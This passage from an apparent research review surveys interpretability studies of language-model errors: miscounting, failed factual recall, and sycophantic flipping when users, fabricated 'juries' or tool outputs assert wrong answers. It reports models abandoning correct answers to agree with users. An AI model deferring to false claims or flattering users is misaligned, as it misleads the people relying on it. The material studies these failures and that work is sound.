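| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the MLP never corrects a wrong count, and it makes the model's correct count of eight apples wrong. With nine to eleven apples, the model still answers 8, so other components must be able to produce the same error.

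Llama-3.2-3B provides better evidence that a count survives. With the averaged output, its answers are right for 8, 9 and 11 apples and off by one for 10, 12 and 15, so the rest of the network probably holds an approximate count. But the average may push the answer towards 11, because that is the model's answer for ten different words. Zeroing the MLP avoids this problem, but then the answer is right only for 8 apples. Venkatesh reports no ablation for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

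Whether Llama-3.2-3B makes the error depends on the format of the list. It miscounts ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces, but answers correctly when they are separated by commas, line breaks or vertical bars. With spaces, the layer-26 MLP favours 14 over 10 by 1.75 logits, while with the other separators it favours 10 by 2.1 to 4.1. In Llama-3.2-1B, the error depends on which item is repeated. The model answers 8 for ten repetitions of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but gives the right count for the digits 0 and 1.

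Venkatesh concludes that the models have learned to associate a list of repeated words with a particular number. That is plausible, but the layer-26 MLP can't be the whole mechanism. When he reworded the question to begin "How many times", the model answered correctly even though this MLP still favoured the wrong answer by 1.06 logits.

### Other explanations for miscounting

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) suggests that the model holds the count in a form its output step can't use, and that nothing overwrites it. Probes could read the count almost perfectly, but the directions that carry it were nearly perpendicular to those that raise the logits of digits, with a cosine of at most 0.032. Two unrelated directions would have a similarly small cosine, so this figure shows only that the stored count doesn't directly favour the right digit. The explanation fits Llama-3.2-1B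 fairly well, since removing the MLP in that model never restored the count.

Larger models also differ from each other. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tests models with up to 32 billion parameters, and some of them do much worse on lists of odd length. Removing the output of a late MLP, or reversing it at half strength, fixed about 20% of failures in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 25% in a 14-billion-parameter one, but only 5.5% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Reversing the output pushes the model away from its usual wrong answer, so some of these fixes may not depend on a stored count.

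*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about counting letters, such as the p's in "apple". The models tested had 2 to 9 billion parameters and scored close to the 33% expected from guessing among 1, 2 and 3. Probes at the end of the word could usually read the right count with over 80% accuracy, but probes at the answer position were less accurate in the one model where the researchers compared positions.

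The logit lens then showed the wrong answer gaining on the right one in the last two layers. Datta and colleagues treat this as suppression of the right answer. But they averaged only over questions the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to end up ahead whether or not the right one ever led.

### Facts a lens can find

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for the same pattern in factual recall. They tested eight models, ranging from 1 to 8 billion parameters, on 500 questions each from PopQA, a dataset about people, places and works. They counted a question as a failure if any other token containing a letter or digit had a higher logit than the first token of the right answer.

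The researchers call the right answer readable if its first token scores higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight decoys. The decoys are answers to other questions of the same type, so a question about a birthplace has other birthplaces as decoys. Each token's score is its highest in any layer between 40% and 90% of the way through the model.

Because the result depends on the reader, they used a logit lens, a tuned lens and a probe trained to pick right answers out from decoys. As a control, they trained an identical probe with a random candidate marked as right. The ranges cover the eight models:

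| Reader | Failures in which the right answer was readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2–30.8% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0–14.9% |
| Logit lens, tuned lens and trained probe all agree | 9.8–16.0% |

The control did about as well as picking one of nine candidates at random, which would succeed 11% of the time. A fair share of the failures therefore contain a trace of the right answer, although different readers often detect it in different failures.

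However, this test doesn't compare the right answer with the wrong one the model gave. The model's answer need not be among the eight decoys, so the right answer can rank above all of them and still rank below the model's answer at every layer.

Ruscio and Thompson also tested whether the trace affects the output. In 60 readable failures per model, they removed the right answer's direction from the residual stream at the layer where it was most readable through the lens. The right answer then fell a further 1.4 to 3.5 logits behind, while removing the same amount in a random direction made almost no difference. Part of this drop is automatic because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but the drop still suggests that later layers had not erased the trace and that it supported the right answer at the output, though too weakly. These results are provisional because they matched some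 records by the text of the question, which could mix up repeated questions.

### Adding support for the right answer

The researchers next measured how much support the final state gives the right answer. With h for the final normalised state and u for the right token's unembedding direction, scaled to length 1,

support = h · u

logit of the right token = support × length of its unembedding vector

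They then raised the support in each failure to T, the median level in questions the model had answered correctly:

edited state = h + (T − support) u

Suppose the support is 4, T is 10 and the unembedding vector has length 1.2. The edit raises the right token's logit from 4.8 to 12. Because the directions of different tokens overlap, the wrong token's logit may also rise, say by 0.3 for each unit of added support, or 1.8 in total. A wrong token that started at 9 would then end at 10.8, below the right token, but one that started at 11 would end at 12.8, still above it. In the eight models, the original wrong token stayed above the right one in 7% to 16% of failures.

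The edit put the right first token on top in 83% to 92% of failures. This is only weak evidence that the model had the answer, because the edit comes after the last layer and what it adds depends on the right answer. Lowering the support for the wrong answer is more informative, and it worked in only 2.6% to 7.6% of failures. If the right answer had usually been a close second, this should have worked more often.

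The researchers paired each failure in which the right answer was readable with one in which it was unreadable but trailed by a similar amount. In all eight models, the edit restored the right answer 7 to 16 percentage points less often when it was readable than when it was not.

A right first token often doesn't lead to a right full answer. With the edit applied while Llama-3.1-8B was generating text, 84.6% of its 358 failures began with the right token, but only 38.0% produced the right full answer. That 38.0% can't be compared with the model's normal accuracy of 28.0%, which covers all 500 questions. The published counts imply that about 16 of the 358 failures, or 4%, had a right full answer without the edit, because some correct names begin with a different token from the one counted as right. The rise from about 4% to 38.0% is large, but the edit also gives the model the beginning of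 the answer, which is a strong hint.

An earlier version of the study applied the final normalisation twice, which badly distorted the results. Ruscio and Thompson corrected the error and withdrew a claim that models fall into two groups with different causes of failure.

### Why common words win

Some tokens tend to get higher logits than others, whatever the question. To estimate this bias, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states across all 500 questions and calculated the logits from that average. These baseline logits were higher for the wrong answer than for the right one in 67% to 82% of failures. They also tended to be higher for common tokens, with a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.57 with the logarithm of word frequency. A model that can't reliably recall an obscure birthplace may therefore be biased towards a frequently mentioned city.

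The wrong answers were the tokens the model had ranked highest, so they would tend to have high baselines even if frequency played no part in the error. To test frequency directly, the researchers removed from the final state the direction most associated with it. This restored the right first token in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures, compared with 0.5% to 2.1% for a random direction. In five newer Qwen3 models, removing the frequency direction worked no better than removing a random one.

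Removing the wrong answer's baseline advantage rarely helps because doing so adds no specific support for the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, this advantage averaged 1.2 logits, so a wrong answer that led by 4 logits would still lead by 2.8 without it. The removal also helps every other rare word, so the model may switch to a different wrong answer.

### The same fact in two formats

Small changes in format can determine whether a model gives the right answer. Ruscio and Thompson searched for questions that a model answered correctly in one format, such as one labeled "Question" and "Answer", but wrongly in another, such as one labeled "Q" and "A". They found 18 to 45 such questions per model. They then copied the model's internal state at the last token position, three quarters of the way through the layers, from the successful run into the failing one and let the remaining layers run normally.

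Copying a state from a successful run restored the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question. The copied state may already contain the answer. But the late layers were still processing the prompt that had produced the error, and the model usually produced the right first token anyway. If those layers had been overriding right answers, they would probably have overridden many of the copied ones too. In these cases, the right answer seems either to be lost earlier or never to form.

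Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, found more direct signs that wrong answers become favored over right ones early. He asked four models 2,256 factual questions with recurring answers, such as a person's country of citizenship. For each layer, he averaged a model's states across all the questions to which it gave the same answer, right or wrong. He then checked whether the model's state on a new question was closest to the average for the answer it went on to give.

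In every model, the share of questions for which this was true jumped at a single layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. When two models gave different answers to a question, each model's state at its jump was closer to the average for its own answer in 66% to 88% of cases. At least one of the two answers must be wrong, so many wrong answers were probably ahead as soon as any answer became readable.

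In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of wrong answers were near misses, in which the model chose the right option when Rana offered it in a multiple-choice question. In these cases, the average state for the right answer was already among the nearest to the model's state at the jump. Moving the state from the wrong answer's average to the right one's corrected 83% to 97% of errors when Rana did it late in the network, but at most 1% before the jump. He notes that the late moves could be writing the answer directly into the output.

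### An audio model that goes wrong early

In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe errors in which the wrong answer appears early and stays. They studied Qwen3-Omni, a 48-layer model that accepts sound as well as text. They gave it each clip either as audio or as a caption the model had written. In one case, it recognised a lion from the sound of its roar but answered "wolf" when it had only the caption.

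The researchers used the logit lens on 73 clips that the model got right from the audio and wrong from the caption. With the caption, the wrong concept took over at a median of 12% of the way through the layers. The readings began to favour the right answer at roughly the same depth when the model was given the real clip instead of silence. In 85% of the clips, the wrong answer had formed before the output layer, and they report that the model typically never revised it.

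The caption had left out the detail needed to identify the sound, so this isn't a case of the model losing a right answer. Later layers had no new information to correct the mistake. The exact depth at which the wrong answers first appeared is also doubtful, because 46 of the 73 appeared in the early layers, where Fan and colleagues call the lens's readings noisy. They base their main claims on the middle layers.

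### Comparison with answers lost under social pressure

Wrong answers to plain factual questions appear at about the same depth as wrong answers suggested by a user. Rana's jump comes at layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B, 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and 26 in Gemma-2-9B. In the experiments with opinions and hints, the suggested letter took the lead about two layers later in each model, at layers 17, 22 and 28. The delay may come from the extra step of turning an answer into a letter. In both settings, the wrong answer seems to lead from around where the model normally retrieves an answer. The counting errors come much later, after at least 85% of the layers.

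Written reasoning usually reduced sycophantic agreement, and it can also help with counting. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters made more errors on lists of odd length than on lists of even length, but this difference disappeared when they were made to enumerate the items.

When a prompt is misleading, attention heads bring in the false labels or the user's opinion, but late MLPs matter most in the counting studies. For factual questions that succeed in one format and fail in another, copying only the late MLP outputs from the successful run restored the right first token in 50% to 90% of cases. Copying only the late attention outputs restored it in 24% to 64% of cases, which was clearly better than copying from a different question in just two of the eight models. This makes sense if the wrong answer comes from the model's weights,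 because the prompt then contains no false claim for attention heads to bring in.

It also makes the errors harder to undo by ablation. Removing opinion heads leaves ordinary retrieval largely intact, but the components that favour the wrong answer to a plain question may also be needed for right answers to others. For example, one MLP in Llama-3.2-3B makes the count wrong for ten apples but corrects it for seven.

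## Which stage of training produces the overriding?

Developers usually train a chat model in three stages, and each could teach it to repeat a wrong answer from its prompt. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text, which rewards it for continuing whatever pattern or claim the text contains. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, trains it on example replies to requests and could teach it to defer to the user. Preference training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the model more likely to give replies that raters prefer, so it could teach the model to please people.

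A training stage could change how often a model gives in without creating the mechanism by which it gives in. For example, it could double the rate just by strengthening existing attention heads. Pretraining alone is enough for a model to give in to false examples, since GPT-J lost right answers without any instruction tuning or preference training. It is harder to tell which stage is responsible when a model gives in to a user's opinion, because raters may reward agreement.

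### What raters reward

Sharma and colleagues made the best-known case against preference training in 2023. They analysed human preference data from Anthropic and found that raters tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Optimising a model for such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

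Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this should happen. Preference training makes a model more sycophantic if agreeing replies are more common among the replies that earn high rewards than among the model's replies in general. The standard idealised result of such training shows why:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

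The constant β sets how close the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its replies, and agreeing earns β more reward than correcting the user. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7, which raises the rate to 40%. If correcting the user earns the extra reward instead, the rate falls to 8%.

In this formula, preference training only reweights replies the model could already give, so it can amplify a tendency but can't create one that had zero probability. However, the formula doesn't describe how the layers produce the output probabilities. A model could reach the same 40% by strengthening existing attention heads or by forming new ones.

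### Deference before any tuning

Early tests of base models, which have had only pretraining, gave conflicting results. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* summarises several of them. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist reran one of their tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user. Also in 2023, Wei and colleagues found sycophancy in Google's larger base PaLM models, and found that instruction tuning increased it.

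These tests were mostly about political, philosophical or research opinions, on which people disagree. They can show that a base model tends to agree with the user, but not that it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

Counting changed answers may also have added to the conflict. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages*, the researchers measured 13 versions of five open models, from base to release, and separated how firmly a model held its answer from how far a claim moved it:

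gap = log P(model's own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

push = gap without the suggestion − gap with it

A model can switch to the suggested answer only if the suggestion's push is at least as large as the original gap between the two answers. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.80 and the suggested one 0.20, which is a gap of 1.4 in log-odds. After tuning, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and the gap is 4.6. The same push of 3 makes the base model switch but not the tuned one.

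In the experiments, a claim placed before the question shifted the answers of every base model. A professor's claim shifted each model's answers more than a claim from an unreliable source, so the models weren't just copying the letter in the prompt. The sources had the same order of influence in the tuned versions, though the effects differed in size and the tuned models were more resistant to changing their answers. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining, which is plausible because ordinary text contains many experts who turn out to be right.

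### A jury of other models

*Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) compared base and tuned models under much stronger pressure. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tested on 400 MMLU humanities questions for which it gave the right answer a probability above 0.8. Three other models wrote short arguments for the same wrong option, and the prompt included these as a jury's verdict. Every prompt ended with "The correct answer is (", which forced Llama to produce a letter next.

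The jury appeared in the user's message, as Llama's own earlier replies, or as the output of a tool. Its arguments were persuasive (strong) or deliberately poor (weak). The table's second-to-last column gives the first layer at which the logit lens begins to favour the wrong letter for at least three layers in a row. The last column gives how often a probe trained on plain prompts still identifies the right letter at the last layer.

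| Source of the wrong answer | Answers flipped | Wrong letter leads from layer | Probe finds right letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| User alone | 44.0% | – | 35.5% |
| Named jury in user's message, weak | 30.25% | – | 53.0% |
| Named jury in user's message, strong | 75.75% | 17 | 18.8% |
| Jury as Llama's own replies, weak | 93.0% | 17 | 5.5% |
| Jury as Llama's own replies, strong | 97.75% | 17 | 1.5% |
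| Jury as tool output, strong | 98.0% | 16 | 0.8% |
| Jury as tool output, weak | 99.75% | 14 | 0.5% |

An appendix gives layer 27 for the user alone. In this model, the user's letter normally takes the lead at about layer 17 when the answer flips, so the later figure probably comes from mixing questions where the answer flipped with questions where it did not. The user was also unusually forceful, naming the right letter and telling the model that anyone who chose it was wrong.

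The "flipped" percentages are based on Llama's internal states, not the letters it wrote. Kumarappan and Mujoo took its states at layer 25 on plain prompts and found a central point for each of the four letters. They counted an answer as flipped if the state under pressure was closer to the jury's letter than to the right one. A state with no information about either letter would count as flipped about half the time. When the researchers used the same central points at a position where they don't fit, every condition scored between 43% and 49%. The 44.0% for the user alone is therefore hard to interpret, though the probe's low accuracy shows that the user's claim had some effect. The figures near 100% are much more reliable.

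Stating that the jurors agree has more effect than naming them. Three unnamed "perspectives" with strong arguments flipped 35.75% of answers, and adding a sentence that all three agreed raised this to 81.0%. When one of three named jurors argued for the right answer, the rate fell from 75.75% to 5.25%. With tool output, the rate was still 44.25% when one juror did so.

Kumarappan and Mujoo then copied Llama's last-position state from the plain prompt into the run with the strong named jury. The copy had no effect up to layer 12, began to restore the right answer at layer 14, and recovered about 97% of the lost probability from layer 18 onwards. Attention outputs carried nearly all of the effect, and MLP outputs almost none. Recovery began at layer 14 even though Chen and colleagues found no usable letter in the copied state before layer 17, so the jury seems to bias retrieval at roughly the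 depth where a single user's opinion does.

The researchers instead describe the effect as the suppression of features involved in ordinary reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits an internal state into many learned features, only a few of which are active at once. In 50 questions, they took the 100 features that the jury had changed most at layer 19 and reset them to their usual averages. The wrong letter lost 21.9 percentage points of probability, but the right one gained only 3.5, and the rest went to the other two wrong letters. If the right answer had been present but outweighed, we might expect it to gain more. But average values can't supply the answer to a particular question, so this is weak evidence either way.

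### Base models and the jury

For the question of training, the main result is the comparison between base and tuned models from four families. It covers three versions of the strong jury. These are the percentages of answers flipped, with the base model first:

| Family | Named jury | Unnamed jury that agrees | Jury as model's own replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9 → 75.8 | 90.6 → 81.0 | 100.0 → 97.8 |
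| Mistral-7B | 58.2 → 87.2 | 73.5 → 56.8 | 96.3 → 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5 → 15.2 | 50.0 → 24.6 | 56.9 → 49.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.8 → 8.3 | 7.6 → 10.7 | 92.1 → 43.2 |

Each figure covers the questions that the given model had answered confidently, so the base and tuned models were measured on different sets of questions. On questions that both had answered confidently, the base model flipped at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

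This is strong evidence that a model doesn't need preference training to adopt a jury's wrong answer. Kumarappan and Mujoo's other conclusion, that later training partly protects models, is less certain. The confidence threshold of 0.8 is only a minimum, so a base model at 0.81 and a tuned one at 0.99 would both pass. The base model could flip more often because it started out less confident, even if the jury pushed both equally.

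The comparison also omits the condition in which only the user gives an answer, which is the closest to ordinary sycophancy. A base model predicts how a text continues. If three voices have given the same answer and nobody has objected, that answer is a sensible guess about what comes next, whether or not it's true. A base model could therefore flip to it without having any tendency to please.

There is less evidence that base and tuned models flip by the same mechanism. The published patching results cover only tuned models, so for base models the argument rests on the layer where the wrong letter takes the lead. In Llama and Mistral, this layer differs by at most two between the base and tuned versions. In Gemma it is layer 10 in both versions, but that is 18 layers before the right letter normally becomes readable, so the lens may be picking up a stray preference between letters.

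### The same heads before and after tuning

Chen and colleagues compared the components directly by repeating their head-by-head patching on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. A base model has no settled convention about who "I" and "you" are, so the researchers replaced the user's opinion with a bare statement such as "The answer is (B)." They gave the tuned model the same statement inside its usual chat format.

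| | Opinion heads | Answer retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the top ten of both models | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between effects in the two models | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Average effect of the top ten, base → tuned | 0.051 → 0.116 | 0.117 → 0.118 |

After tuning, the opinion heads had more than twice the effect, while the retrieval heads hardly changed. Picking the ten heads strongest in the tuned model exaggerates growth, because some of them will rank that high by chance. But the retrieval heads show no such growth, and across all the early heads, the effect in the tuned model rose by 1.33 for each unit of effect in the base model.

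Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training (everything after pretraining) amplifies a mechanism that already exists. The overlap between the heads is good evidence that the mechanism exists before post-training. The evidence for amplification is less clear because the effect is measured as a share of each model's own change in preference. A head's share could be higher after post-training because the head grew stronger, or because the base model spread the same function over more components.

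Another doubt is that the prompt states "The answer is (B)." and then ends with "The answer is (", so simply repeating the earlier text would also produce B. Chen and colleagues report their test for induction heads only for the tuned model.

They compared the models only on questions that met their criteria in both, so the results don't show which one flips more often. Even if tuning strengthened the opinion heads, the tuned model could flip less often than its base, provided its right answers started with a large enough lead.

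### Changing the rate

Later training can greatly raise or lower the rate. Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta built from the same base weights with updated post-training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% to 3.5%. It rose 3.6-fold after DPO in another pair, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. The effect of tuning also differed between model families in Deng's study of the wrong-dip.

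The heads that respond to false statements changed much less. In Llama-3.1-70B, 57 of the 72 most important heads for judging a user's opinion were also among the 72 most important for judging an isolated statement. In Llama-3.3-70B, the number was 51. Some of this overlap appears before any tuning. In the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two tasks shared seven of their top 15 heads, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

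Pandey also removed the direction in the residual stream that separates wrong opinions from right ones. This raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. He concludes that alignment training masks the circuit behind sycophancy without removing it.

A simpler explanation is that Meta's newer training may have taught the model to act more on the signal, which normally helps these models disagree. Losing the signal would then do more harm. Without it, Llama-3.3-70B would agree with about 30% of wrong opinions, still below the older model's 39% with the signal intact. The heads that detect mistakes have survived, but this doesn't show that whatever makes the model agree has survived too.

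Pandey then used DPO to train two models against sycophancy, each on 1,000 preference pairs built from trivia questions. The preferred reply corrected the user when the user was wrong and agreed when the user was right, so the model could not succeed by always disagreeing. A control version used the same prompts but shuffled which reply counted as preferred.

| Model | Agreement with wrong opinions | Probe AUROC, before → after | Probe AUROC, control |
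|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 28% → 2% | 0.844 → 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 52% → 28% | 0.674 → 0.648 | 0.676 |

Agreement fell by 93% and 46%. The probe, which was trained to tell wrong opinions from right ones, did almost as well as before when tested on true and false statements. Training therefore changed how the models responded to false claims much more than how well they could detect them. The behavioural figures are rough because the held-out data contained only 50 wrong opinions per model. The test prompts also used the same wording as the training prompts, so the models may have learned how to answer that form of question.

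### Backing down in conversation

The evidence that post-training is responsible is stronger for a different behaviour, in which a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages*, base models mostly kept their answers after "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every tuned version gave up right answers more often than its base model, even when the answers compared were held equally firmly. When the user named an alternative, most tuned models abandoned firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. A model that treated the objection as evidence should have kept its firmly held answers more often.

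Other researchers disagree about base models and about the stage responsible. Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up their answers about half the time under a bare challenge. Blank and colleagues found that the tendency to give in to similar challenges grew mainly during preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which follows OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 through each stage of training, attributes sycophancy mainly to pretraining and instruction tuning. These studies used different tests, and a base model may keep its answer only because it doesn't treat the objection as addressed to it.

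Chen and colleagues compared attention heads in base and tuned models only for stated opinions, so it is still unknown whether post-training creates the heads specific to "Are you sure?" or gives existing ones a new use.

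## Is the overriding a learned disposition or a processing failure?

Training affects how often misleading prompts lead models to wrong answers, but it also affects everything else models do, including their ordinary mistakes. To decide whether these wrong answers are more like a learned disposition or a processing failure, we need to define both terms.

A learned disposition is a stable tendency, produced by training, that responds to what someone says and who says it. A model disposed to agree with its user would do so across many wordings, and more for some speakers than for others. In a processing failure, something unrelated to any such tendency keeps the right answer from reaching the output. Llama-3.2-3B may have this kind of failure, since it counts ten apples correctly when commas separate them but answers 14 when spaces do.

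A model can also go wrong through ordinary learning from context. Training rewards models for picking up tasks and facts from their prompts, so this mechanism may be working as it should when a prompt full of errors leads to a wrong answer. Halawi and colleagues partly describe their results this way. In their view, the model learns too much from false examples because it picks up the errors along with the task, much as a model trained on badly labelled data reproduces the bad labels. They mention that Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, was more likely to write insecure code when the prompt already contained some.

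### If the examples swap the labels

Suppose a prompt contains forty film reviews, with "negative" after every favorable one and "positive" after every unfavorable one. The prompt's writer may have made the same mistake forty times, or may be using the two words with their meanings swapped. Many people filling in the next label would follow the pattern.

A short calculation shows how quickly the pattern should win. Imagine a learner that starts by giving swapped labels a one-in-a-million chance, and assumes that 90% of labels follow whichever convention the author uses. Each swapped example is nine times as likely (0.9 / 0.1) under the swapped convention as under the ordinary one, so

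odds that the labels are swapped after n examples ≈ 9^n / 1,000,000

The odds are about 0.5 after six examples and 4.8 (a probability of 83%) after seven. After forty, the learner is almost certain. By this standard, a model that kept giving the ordinary labels would have learned badly from its prompt.

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models follow such patterns. They flipped a growing share of the labels in six two-label tasks, with 16 examples per class, and scored the answers against the true labels. With every label flipped, a model that was usually 90% accurate would drop to 10% if it learned the swap perfectly. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, about 84% of the way to a perfect swap. The GPT-3 models fell only to chance, and smaller models in other families changed little. The researchers concluded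 that the ability to follow flipped labels emerges as models get larger.

Those models date from 2022 or earlier, and later results are less clear. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, giving them up to eight examples with swapped labels. On two sets of film reviews, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right 47% and 48% of the time after swapped examples, compared with over 92% after correct ones. Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples can't change what label words mean to models of this size. The paper's main result, an override rate of exactly zero, doesn't support this, because the rate counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible. The accuracy figures suggest that the swapped examples partly affected the model's answers, since a model that ignored them would have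 stayed above 90% and one that learned the swap would have fallen below 10%.

The same model's results on news topics, which have four labels, look more like confusion. Swapped examples cut accuracy from 85.6% to 43.9%, but only 20.8% of the answers matched the swapped label, close to the 18.7% expected if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong labels. However, eight examples may be too few to infer a rule for four classes, and Krishna Kumar's prompts also began by telling the model to classify the text in the ordinary way.

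More examples seem to help a language model follow flipped labels. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits a mathematical model of belief updating to a language model's answers on financial sentiment with flipped labels. It reports a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual behaviour, and finds that getting the language model to follow flipped labels takes many more examples than getting it to adopt a persona. We would expect this if the ordinary meanings of the labels act as a strong starting belief.

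Size may matter less than the 2023 results suggested. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model tested learned tasks with flipped labels from examples, including some with fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. A few of these were state-space models, which carry information forward in a running state and have no attention heads. Attention heads therefore aren't required for following flipped labels, although the models that had them gained the most from extra examples. The type of task matters too. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), examples alone worked very badly on a task that asked whether a series of steps leads back to its start, with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped. Fine-tuning did much better.

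GPT-J falls somewhere in the middle. Forty permuted examples lowered its accuracy to about chance, whereas a learner that had fully worked out the permutation would have scored far below chance.

### What the unrelated labels rule out

The best evidence against learning from context is the control in which Halawi and colleagues replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". GPT-J's middle layers beat chance with the original words but not with the letters, so the model doesn't treat the original words as arbitrary codes.

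But the learner in the calculation also starts with the labels' ordinary meanings and gives them up only as examples accumulate. If GPT-J's middle layers reflect those meanings and its late attention heads bring in the examples, that would explain why the logit lens shows a right answer midway and a worse one at the end. The control therefore rules out learning that starts with no meanings for the labels, but not learning that starts with the ordinary ones and revises them.

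The result with half-correct labels is harder to explain. When twenty examples support each convention, they cancel out, and the learner should stay with the ordinary one. But GPT-J still lost about 12 points of accuracy. Perhaps it treated the labels as random, in which case nothing favours either answer. Or perhaps its heads were just copying the labels they attended to, without any real inference.

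Training also affects how much weight a model gives to the examples. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, their instruction-tuned versions. With every label flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while Flan-PaLM's never fell below chance. The tuned models were still better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", so tuning had made them rely more on a label's ordinary meaning without weakening their ability to learn from examples. Other kinds of instruction tuning may not increase this reliance, since text-davinci-002 was also instruction-tuned and readily followed flipped labels.

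*Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports the reverse effect. Fine-tuning on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels made instruction-tuned models much better at following flipped labels, although the training data contained no flipped labels. Training therefore shapes how much a model relies on its prompt over its own knowledge, which makes the distinction between learning from context and a learned disposition less clear.

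### A user's opinion as evidence

We can ask the same question about opinions. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and the user's option 0.15. Users in general name the right option 80% of the time, and each of the three wrong ones about 6.7% of the time. Then

odds of the user's option against the model's own = (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.067) ≈ 3

and the model should switch. If it had started with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.03, the odds would be 0.4 and it should keep its answer. In most of the experiments on opinions, the user was always wrong, but nothing in a single prompt reveals this. A policy of trusting users who are usually right would therefore look like a pure fault.

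In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, most of the tuned models gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. That looks more like a disposition to give way than a processing failure.

### Five tests

Several of the earlier findings bear on which account is right. The table sets out what each account leads us to expect.

| Test | Learned disposition | Processing failure | Learning from context |
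|---|---|---|---|
| Do the same components matter in every wording? | Yes | Not necessarily, since a small change of format may remove the error | Yes, including when the prompt is right |
| Does the source of the claim matter? | Yes, especially its relation to the model | No | Yes, according to its reliability |
| Can researchers remove the components without losing accuracy? | Yes | Often not, if the components also do ordinary work | Only where the prompt contains nothing useful |
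| Does the model carry a signal of the error while giving the wrong answer? | Perhaps | Perhaps | Not necessarily |
| Does the behaviour exist before preference training? | Only if earlier training taught it | Either | Yes |

Removing the attention heads that carry a user's opinion can distinguish a learned disposition from learning from context, but only if researchers measure accuracy when the user is right and the model is unsure. Removal will lower accuracy in those cases if the heads are part of a general ability to learn from context. Under either account, it may not lower accuracy on questions without an opinion.

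An error signal is harder to interpret because it is compatible with both explanations. Training could produce a disposition to agree whether or not the model registers the user's error. A processing failure could also leave the signal intact but keep it from reaching the components that would use it.

The next table applies the tests to five situations. "Untested" means that the main studies of that situation give no result.

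| Situation | Same components | Source matters | Removal without loss | Error signal | Before preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False demonstrations | Yes, across 14 datasets in GPT-J | Untested | Yes in GPT-J, but most of the effect remains | Untested, though the lens finds some right answers midway | Yes |
| Stated opinions | Yes, across four kinds of prompt | Yes for outside sources, hardly for users' claims about themselves | Largely, on questions without an opinion | Disputed | Yes, possibly in a weaker form |
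| "Are you sure?" | Untested across wordings | Untested | Untested; steering gave mixed results | Untested, though some heads carry the first answer | Studies conflict |
| Persuasive passages | Yes, for decision heads | Untested for single passages; for juries, the channel matters | Untested; a trained correction cost little on facts and much on web documents | Untested | Yes for juries, untested for single passages |
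| Miscounting | No, since the error depends on separators and wording | Not applicable | No | Unclear, since probes may read prompt length | Untested |

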